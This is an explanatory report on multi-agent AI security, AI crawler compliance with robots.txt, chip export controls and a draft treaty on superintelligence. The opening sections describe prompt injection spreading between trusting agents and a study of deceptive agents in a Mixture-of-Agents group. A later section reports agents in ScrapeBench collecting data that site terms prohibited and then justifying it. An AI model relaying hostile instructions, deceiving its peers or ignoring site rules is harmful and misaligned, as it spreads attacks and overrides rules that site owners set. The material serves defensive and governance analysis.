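A language model receives both its instructions and its information as text. A naive agent may therefore treat a message from another agent as an instruction, act on it and include it in its own messages. The next agent then receives it from a peer that it has good reason to trust. Chu describes how a single compromised agent can spread harm this way through a company's whole network of agents. Hostile content can also stay in an agent's memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later, so the agent may look reliable until then.

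Agents that act on hostile messages undermine threshold guarantees, because each one counts towards the limit $f$ just as the attacker does. Suppose a network of 100 agents can tolerate 33 Byzantine ones, and the attacker and every agent that accepts its message each pass it to two new agents, which also accept it. There are then 3 deviating agents after one round, 31 after four and 63 after five, so the guarantee fails even though the designer was right that there was only one attacker.

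Real agents would reject some of these messages. If each affected agent passes the message to $m$ new agents and each of them accepts it with probability $p$, it recruits $R = pm$ others on average. When $R$ is below 1, the spread dies out, and $b$ attackers lead to an average of

$$\frac{b}{1-R}$$

deviating agents, including themselves. To keep that average within $f$, the number of attackers can be at most $f(1-R)$.

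With $m=5$ and $f=33$, the network can withstand about 16 attackers on average if agents accept 10% of hostile messages, but only 6 if they accept 16%. Above 20%, $R$ exceeds 1 and even one attacker may be too many. The right choice of $f$ therefore depends on how many attackers there are, how easily the agents are fooled, and how many others each agent talks to.

Copies of the same model make correlated errors, so $p$ for a particular message may be close to 1 among them, even if the model rejects most other hostile messages. But agents can also pass on warnings. Warnings from honest agents held back the spread of cheating in Vaid's networks, although a hostile agent could send false warnings about honest ones.

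### One deceptive agent among seven

Groups of language models often answer questions better than a single model. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tests how much of this advantage remains when one member deceives the others. It uses a design called Mixture of Agents, in which three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a seventh writes the final answer from the second set.

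A judge model compared answers to 805 general questions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with those from an early version of GPT-4. After a correction for length, Llama won 38.1% of the comparisons by itself and 49.2% as the final model in a group. When Wolf and colleagues made one model in the group's second layer deceptive, Llama's win rate fell to 37.9%, erasing the benefit of the group.

The loss was greater in a reading test where the final model couldn't see the passage and each of its helpers saw only part of it. The final model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 37.9% without help, 92.8% with six honest helpers, and 44.3% when one of the six was deceptive.

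These are the worst cases Wolf and colleagues found. When all six helpers could read the whole passage, one deceiver lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8%, with Llama 3.1 70B as the final model. On the general questions, weaker deceivers lowered the group's accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points instead of 11. The models all date from 2024, and current ones may be harder to fool.

Honest models also passed deception along in the reading test. In one version, all three models in the first layer were deceptive and all three in the second were honest. The honest models had the passage and knew the correct answer, but they were also instructed to consider the first layer's arguments. The final model then scored 23.2%, about half its score without help. When the three deceivers were in the second layer instead, and wrote to the final model directly, it scored 64.2%, partly because the deceivers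 had read honest arguments first, which made their deception less effective.

In other runs, Wolf and colleagues gave some models a wrong answer and let them argue for it in good faith. One such model lowered accuracy by 1 point, but three in the first layer lowered it by 31 points.

A simple defence recovered most of the loss by sorting the second layer's answers into two groups by similarity and discarding the smaller group. This raised accuracy in the worst reading test from 44% to 82%, and on the general questions it restored the full benefit of working together. But the defence relies on an honest majority. If two of the three models in the second layer gave the same deceptive answer, it would probably discard the honest one.

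### How many crawlers obey robots.txt

Website owners can publish a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) which pages to leave alone. This rule of conduct dates from 1994 and later became an internet standard, but compliance is voluntary, as *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues, 2025) explains. Researchers can measure how many crawlers comply.

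The value of partial compliance with robots.txt depends on the site owner's aim. Every crawler that complies reduces the server's load a little, but if the owner wants to keep a text out of AI systems, one crawler that ignores the file can be enough to defeat that aim.

TollBit, a company that monitors bots and sells publishers a way to charge the bots, publishes the most regular figures. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate. Digiday reported that by the fourth quarter the figure was 30%, and 42% for ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question.

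PPC Land (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached pages the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their files. The 15% is a share of fetchers, while the 2025 figures are shares of requests, so it doesn't show that compliance has improved.

The figures come from the traffic logs of TollBit's customers. The 2026 analysis covered 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. Bots ignored the typical European site's rules nearly three times as often as the typical North American site's, so the European figure may not apply elsewhere. A bot that few sites name in their files has few chances to break a rule, so it may look better behaved than it is.

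TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) acknowledges that its figures mainly cover bots that identify themselves. Bots that hide their identity are probably less compliant. In August 2025, according to *terms.txt* (2026), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare reported that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared bots to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared one.

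Kim (2025) and five co-authors tested compliance directly in controlled tests on 36 websites at Duke University, using the server logs to follow 130 declared bots. Bots obeyed stricter rules less often, as one would expect if compliance depends on how much a rule burdens the bot's operator. Some bots also pretended to be better-known ones.

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search agents and found that OpenAI's and xAI's did not honour robots.txt. OpenAI says in its documentation that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each request. Anthropic says its bots follow the file even for such requests. OpenAI's bot arguably acts for a person, much as a browser does, but a browser shows the page to that person, while an AI agent passes it to software. Part of the measured non-compliance therefore reflects a dispute over whom the rules cover. An assistant that obeys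 the file can't use some pages that its rivals can.

Reading a rule doesn't ensure that an agent follows it either. *ScrapeBench* (2026) gave AI agents the task of collecting data from websites, some of which prohibited it. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT fetched robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, but complied only 14.2% of the time. The prohibition was often in the terms of service but not in robots.txt. When agents explained why they had collected data from a site that prohibited it, about 70% of the explanations cited permission in robots.txt. Many of these agents seem to have looked for a rule, found a permissive one and overlooked the other.

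### Verified identity

Bots can lie about who they are, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) lists signed requests among several proposed fixes. The company behind an agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a public key. This needs both companies that sign and websites that check, but it can help early adopters. A company that signs its requests stops others from impersonating its agents on any site that checks, even if no other company signs.

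A signature shows who sent a request, but not whether the sender will behave well. An agent can also stay anonymous by leaving its requests unsigned and posing as a person's browser. To prevent this, a site would have to refuse all unsigned requests, which would shut out human visitors unless their browsers signed requests too.

The law doesn't yet clearly require agents to identify themselves. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a preliminary order that a retailer had won against a shopping agent. The dispute was over the developer's decision not to identify the agent to the retailer's site. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) proposes to identify agents by the traces they leave when they use a site. This wouldn't require agents to cooperate, but an agent that knew of the method could try to disguise its traces.

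*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) suggests registries and unique identifiers for AI systems, modelled on the transponders that broadcast a ship's identity and position. However, an agent's owner can decline to register it, just as a ship's crew can switch off its transponder. A registry would therefore protect others only if they refused to deal with unregistered agents.

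### Reputation

An agent can keep its own record of who has cheated it without anyone else's help. But if 1,000 agents each rely only on their own records, a hostile agent can cheat all of them once. Shared records, like those in AEP, can stop it much sooner, but only if enough agents report what happened to them and few of them lie. A bad rating can be unfair even if it is signed, because the signature only proves who gave it.

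Reputation also requires identities that are hard to replace. In AEP, an agent's identity is typically tied to a cryptographic key, and anyone can create a new key. An agent with a bad record could therefore come back as a newcomer. Other agents could protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers, but this would also exclude honest ones.

The attackers in Wang's experiment were easy to identify because they gave false material whenever another agent asked. An attacker that helped honestly for months before committing a single valuable fraud would have an excellent record until the fraud. Reputation also depends on agents noticing bad help, which is easier with code they can run than with advice they can't check.

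### Refusal by gatekeepers

A website can refuse to send its pages to bots instead of asking them to stay away. Many sites leave this to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked AI agents and training-data crawlers from pages with advertisements on domains that are new to its service. It also tries to deter bots from misusing its system for declaring how they will use content, by removing the "Verified" status of those that do.

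This repair requires the least cooperation from others. A site can block a bot without the bot's cooperation, and the block works even if no other site adopts it. But the threat of losing access deters a bot's owner only if many sites use the same gatekeeper, which gives one company considerable power to decide which agents can use the web. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* calls the company's own enforcement "far more effective" than voluntary standards like robots.txt, but Cloudflare has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

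Refusing bots can also reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land cites a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton that found that news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A gatekeeper can also refuse only the bots it recognises. Newer AI browsers look like human visitors in a site's logs, as TollBit points out, so a stricter gatekeeper has to either let some AI browsers through or turn some human visitors away.

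## Chip export controls and the computing power that escapes them

Gatekeepers are strongest when they control something that people can't get elsewhere. A bot that a website turns away can pose as a human visitor, but a company that can't buy advanced AI chips has few good substitutes. A few firms, led by Nvidia, design these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the best ones. The designers and TSMC all depend on American technology. Since October 2022, the United States has used this narrow supply chain to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get.

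### Who has to comply

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips are powerful enough to control. Anyone sending these chips to a restricted country needs a licence, for resales as well as first sales. A reseller in Singapore who ships Nvidia chips to China without a licence breaks US law even if the chips have never been in the United States. Sellers also need a licence if they know that a restricted company will end up with the chips. In US export law, knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable, so sellers can't avoid the requirement by not asking who the chips are for.

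Keeping the chips out of China takes the cooperation of many parties:

| Party | What it has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Check who is buying | It sells to a front company |
| Chip factory and packager | Check whose chips it is making | A restricted company orders through another firm |
| Server builder | Check that buyers can use what they order | Staff sell to a company that passes the servers on |
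| Distributor | Refuse to supply restricted users | It relabels the goods and ships them |
| Data-centre operator abroad | Keep the chips and control who uses them | It sells them on or rents them out |
| Customs service in a transit country | Inspect shipments and check permits | Officers miss a false declaration |
| BIS | Investigate and punish violations | It has too few people to do so |

Several of these parties can catch the same shipment, so a single lapse doesn't always let chips through. But smugglers choose their routes, and they need only one where every check fails.

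Even with full compliance, a lot of computing power reached China at first. The 2022 rules restricted chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Chinese customers legally bought about 237,000 of these before BIS restricted them too in October 2023. They then bought a weaker model, the H20, until April 2025, about 1.5 million in all. ChinaTalk estimates that all the foreign chips bought legally have the combined computing power of about 460,000 Nvidia H100s.

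### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is *Diversion and resale*, which the research group Epoch AI published in April 2026. It gives a 90% chance that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the computing power in China and about as much as the American AI company xAI had at the time.

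Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips twice, once by counting chips that left the legal supply chain and once by counting chips that reached buyers. The first estimate adds up publicly alleged cases of diversion, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server builder Supermicro of sending \$2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

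Neither case shows that all of these chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment alleges that most of the servers went there, but explicitly traces only \$510 million worth. The Megaspeed figure is just the difference between two counts, and under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China. The evidence is firmer in some smaller cases, such as one in which a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s.

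Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or overstated allegations, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second correction is much larger, and it depends on the share of smuggling that investigators found. The true total would be 1.25 times the detected amount if they had found 80% of it, and ten times if they had found 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate of this share is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. After both corrections, the diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

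The second estimate starts with the resale market in China, where selling these chips is legal and reporters could interview the sellers. It multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who did not use resellers. The median is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

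The combined range starts at 290,000, higher than the low end of either estimate, because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two. The narrower range is justified if the estimates' errors are independent, but they may not be. Five of the alleged cases appear in both estimates, and \$1 billion of resales in 2025 may include some of the Supermicro servers. The published range is therefore probably too narrow.

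### Other estimates and the Malaysian trade gap

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS extrapolated from news reports about two methods. Some smugglers used shell companies to buy small batches from resellers, while others set up real cloud companies abroad, bought chips in bulk and sent some of them on. A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips.

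ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own estimate for 2025. The table compares these with Epoch AI's estimates, in H100-equivalents with 90% ranges.

| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), from ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumed smugglers moved more of the newest and fastest chips. The three estimates support one another less than they seem to, since ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch AI took part of its resale model from it. They also depend heavily on a few cases. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000.

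Trade statistics also provide evidence of smuggling. China recorded \$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only \$0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would be expected to produce a gap in this direction, because smugglers have good reason to deceive Malaysian customs but little reason to deceive Chinese customs. At the Supermicro case's ratio of price to computing power, the \$3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

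This gap alone doesn't prove smuggling. Two countries often record the same trade differently, especially when goods only pass through one of them, and not every server contains controlled chips. Adding the gap to Epoch AI's total could also count the same shipments twice.

Investigators who look for individual transactions can document far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data from 2023 to 2025 and found 50 diverted shipments worth about \$13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in half a year. C4ADS considers these counts almost certainly too low, but they show how much of the larger estimates rests on inference.

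### Small leaks and a small rival

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. They still supply a third of the computing power in China, because China gets so little from other sources.

Let $W$ be the world's computing power, $\lambda$ the share of it that smugglers bring into China, and $D$ what China has from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips then make up a fraction

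$$\frac{\lambda W}{D+\lambda W}$$

of the computing power in China. ChinaTalk's figures give about 1.36 million H100-equivalents for $D$, and $W$ is about 20 million. To keep smuggled chips below a tenth of the total, $\lambda$ would have to be less than 0.8%. If the world's supply grows faster than China's own, the controls have to become even tighter to keep the fraction from rising.

The number of chips each rule-breaker handles matters more than the number of rule-breakers. In Epoch AI's list, one student accounts for six chips and the Supermicro case for about 80,000. Under a guarantee whose threshold is based on the number of deviating agents, these two cases would count equally.

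### Renting chips without importing them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally import a chip could often rent the same chip abroad. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could import Nvidia chips, keep them there and let a customer in Beijing use them remotely. The customer could then get the computing power that the controls were meant to deny, without anyone breaking the rules.

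Some customers didn't need a fast connection. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents (90% range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than they got from any other source. This estimate is even less certain than the one for smuggling, because cloud companies don't disclose how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But training mainly requires fast connections between the chips in a data centre, and the trip to Malaysia suggests that the data can be delivered separately.

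Remote access makes it harder to tell how Chinese developers get their chips. In November 2026, researchers reported signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). These signs can show which chips a developer used, but not whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

### The rule of November 2026

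The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a foreign subsidiary of such a company.

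The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by spreading chips over several buildings.

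The rule also covers changes of use. An operator who bought chips for local customers needs a licence before renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers. Operators already doing this have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the shipments, but they still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Chip factories must also run stricter checks on some designers who might be ordering for someone else.

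Supporters think the rule corrects an inconsistency, since a chip can train the same model whether a company owns or rents it. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Large data centres are also easier to monitor than smuggled chips because they stay in one place. They need more chips every few years, so the threat of losing future supplies should matter much more to their operators than to a smuggler who plans to disappear after one sale.

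### Doubts about enforcement

An operator can apply the rule only if it knows who its customers are. C4ADS found that several layers of companies hide Megaspeed's owners, who may have ties to China, and a Chinese customer could rent chips through a similar structure. An honest operator that accepted the customer's papers would then be a naive agent, because it would believe it was following the rule while supplying a company the rule is meant to exclude.

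The exemption for recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping and social media sites, adds another difficulty. To apply it properly, an operator would need to know whether a customer is using its chips for recommender systems or for large AI models. ChinaTalk's largest single uncertainty is a cluster in Malaysia involving the American company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance has an obvious legitimate use for recommender systems and also develops large AI models.

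The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has limited means to check compliance. In 2025 its budget for enforcing export controls was about \$55 million, and CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made more than twice that in profit from three known cases. BIS also has to enforce a rule it didn't write, since the Treasury and the National Security Council were responsible for the text, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they had never seen this happen before.

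Much therefore depends on the countries where the chips are. Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for American AI chips in 2025, and its officers intercepted \$12.2 million worth of servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The seizure was a success, but it equals only 0.4% of the gap in the trade statistics. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which gives their governments a reason to do more to stop it.

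The threat of controls also affects companies that may have done nothing wrong. Days before the rule came out, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) reports that Malaysia was also considering Huawei's AI chips, partly because of steep discounts. Countries that can buy from Huawei have less reason to fear losing access to Nvidia's chips.

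Closing one route can also push buyers towards another. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers sold over \$1 billion of AI chips in China within about three months, according to a *Financial Times* report that Epoch AI cites. If the November rule cuts off rented chips, smuggling may become more profitable again.

CNAS proposes a fix that relies less on intermediaries. To import more chips, owners outside the United States would have to use software to prove periodically that the chips they already had were not in China. BIS could then treat a missing proof as a warning, much as a computer can treat another computer's silence past a deadline as a fault. Owners could still try to fake the proof, but BIS would no longer have to wait for an indictment to learn that chips were missing.

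### What leakage does to the aim

How much these leaks matter depends on what the controls are for. Suppose the aim is to keep a country's developers below some dangerous level of computing power. Leaks do no harm as long as the total stays under that level, but the control fails once somebody gathers enough chips to exceed it. The 97% of chips that smugglers didn't get are then no consolation. (Treaties that cap computing power face the same problem, and hidden data centres as well.)

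If xAI's computing power at the end of 2025 had been above the danger level, then by Epoch AI's median estimate, the total smuggled into China would have been too. The main protection would be that the chips are scattered. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time, and ChinaTalk notes that owners of large smuggled clusters can't get repairs from Nvidia. But this protection depends on market conditions, and a determined buyer could overcome it.

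If the aim is to slow a rival, every chip that the controls keep out still helps. Suppose a country has computing power $D$, which grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and leaks add $s$. Without the leaks, the country would reach the same total later, by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln(1+s/D)}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

The table applies this to 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access, with $D$ at 1.36 million.

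| Leak | If $D$ doubles each year | If $D$ triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling alone | 7 months | 4 months |
| Smuggling and remote access | 14 months | 9 months |

These figures are delays in computing power, which may not equal the delays in what AI models can do. They also measure only how much the leaks shortened the delay caused by the controls. The length of that delay depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, which nobody can observe.

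### Have the controls slowed China?

The strongest evidence that chip export controls have worked is the gap in computing power between the United States and China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

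China's own factories haven't filled the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Developers have also preferred American chips when they could get them. CNAS had data on 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips.

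Chinese customers evidently wanted more chips than the controls let them buy, although American companies might have bought far more than Chinese ones even without controls, because they spend more on AI. Chinese customers bought almost \$18 billion worth of H20s while they could, and sometimes paid smugglers one and a half to two times the normal price for better chips.

Chinese models, however, are only about seven months behind the leading American ones, according to an Epoch AI comparison cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Chips also weren't always scarce in China. CNAS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent there than in the United States.

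Developers with far less computing power can still build models that are nearly as good, because they can learn from published research and use their chips more efficiently. The evidence that the controls have limited China's computing power is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they have slowed its models. A seven-month lag might have been much longer without smuggling and rented chips, or about the same with no controls at all.

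## International limits on AI with non-members and hidden sites

Chip export controls try to keep computing power away from particular countries. A treaty to stop anyone from building dangerous AI is more difficult, because it must account for chips everywhere, including those its own members hide from one another. One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, so the draft would halt its development, for decades if necessary.

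### What the draft would restrict

The draft limits the training of AI models by the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | No restriction |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above $10^{23}$ | Banned |

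Developers have long since passed these limits. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than $10^{25}$. People could keep using existing models.

Each member would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about \$500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. By the team's estimate, a cluster of that size would take two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations.

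Better training methods steadily weaken any limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips, as well as research that would help people evade inspectors.

An Executive Council governs the agreement by consensus. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and each can veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work.

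### One project outside the agreement

In a reply to critics, MIRI accepts that a single reckless project in a country that never joined could undo the restraint of all the members. The agreement can still work if many countries without chips stay out, but it fails if even one non-member builds superintelligence.

Partial adoption also slows the most cautious governments first, because they join while reckless ones carry on. Pledges by AI companies have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

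Whether a pact that restrains only careful developers is worse than none depends on how much their caution reduces the risk. Suppose careful developers of superintelligence would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time and reckless ones 50% of the time. The pact would then delay superintelligence by a few years but raise the risk from 10% to 50%. If both kinds would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, the pact would still bring the delay and would add hardly any risk. MIRI's view is close to the second case, which helps explain why it worries less than many of its critics about giving others the lead.

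Non-member countries can also weaken the agreement without building anything dangerous themselves. Members might secretly move research to these countries, and skilled researchers might emigrate to them. Companies there could undercut competitors bound by the rules, which would give firms in undecided countries a reason to lobby against joining.

### MIRI's answer, step by step

MIRI first argues that non-members won't have the chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Members would by default refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, whose existing chips would gradually wear out.

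This greatly reduces the number of governments that have to comply, but the agreement still needs every country that hosts part of the supply chain or owns many chips. Taiwan's disputed status complicates its membership, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which it accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's membership matters even more, because China is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain and, if it stayed out, could eventually supply other non-members too.

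Monitoring members' clusters is meant to stop outsiders from renting chips they can't buy. American export controls did not cover such rentals until November 2026.

MIRI would also reward countries for joining and penalize those that don't. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer members would get technical help. Non-members would face trade restrictions and import bans on their AI services. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suffered severe sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway. The world has so far survived that failure, but by MIRI's reasoning it might not survive a similar one with superintelligence.

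If a project goes ahead regardless, the draft lets any member act against it. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the site. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities as precedents, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

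For the same reason, nobody could easily force the United States or China to comply. The draft allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites, but they require consensus on the Council, so as the draft is worded, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Although unanimity protects computers that approve payments, it is dangerous here because a blocked inspection can let a violation continue.

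Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other and receive everything the technical body learns. But the two members that matter most would then depend mainly on intelligence and deterrence.

Either country could also leave, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A government that wanted to win a race would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as off switches in each other's clusters or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, but leave them out of the draft.

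### Three tasks for inspectors

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide verification into three tasks for inspectors: finding existing hidden computing capacity, keeping newly made chips out of hidden sites, and checking that monitored chips do only permitted work.

Inspectors have a crude last resort for two of these tasks. They can cut a monitored facility's power if they can't tell what it is doing, and they can halt a factory's production if they can't track its chips. They have no such option for a site they don't know about, but if no new chips escape tracking, they only need to search for hidden capacity once, when the agreement begins.

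Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the suggested measures deal with chips already under control. Finding hidden sites gets less attention, although it becomes impossible first as violations require less computing power.

### How large a site could stay hidden

Analysts recognize data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. Sizes here are in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100.

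| Size of site | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them. This figure rests on one study, in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

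Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. There are enough untraced chips to fill such a site. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave around a million unaccounted for, and smugglers alone may have moved hundreds of thousands into China.

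Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about smaller sites. In their timetable, authorities find all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days, those above 100 within a hundred days and the rest within two years. The authorities would use sales records, police powers and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. These methods should work well against a company hiding chips from its own government, but much less well if the government is hiding them, because it controls the police and can falsify the records. Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how the United States and China would check each other, so their limit doesn't settle that case either.

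A concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would still need about 100 megawatts of power. Its power lines would be visible from space, and so would the digging needed to bury them. The most obvious way to hide the site would be to disguise it as another heavy user of electricity, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter.

### What a hidden site could do

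Suppose a hidden site has 100,000 chips, each able to perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity on average. To perform $10^{27}$ operations, it would need

$$\frac{10^{27}}{100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 290 days. Two of the eight proposals set their absolute limit at $10^{27}$ operations, and another sets it at $10^{25}$. With the same assumptions, sites of different sizes would reach the various limits as follows.

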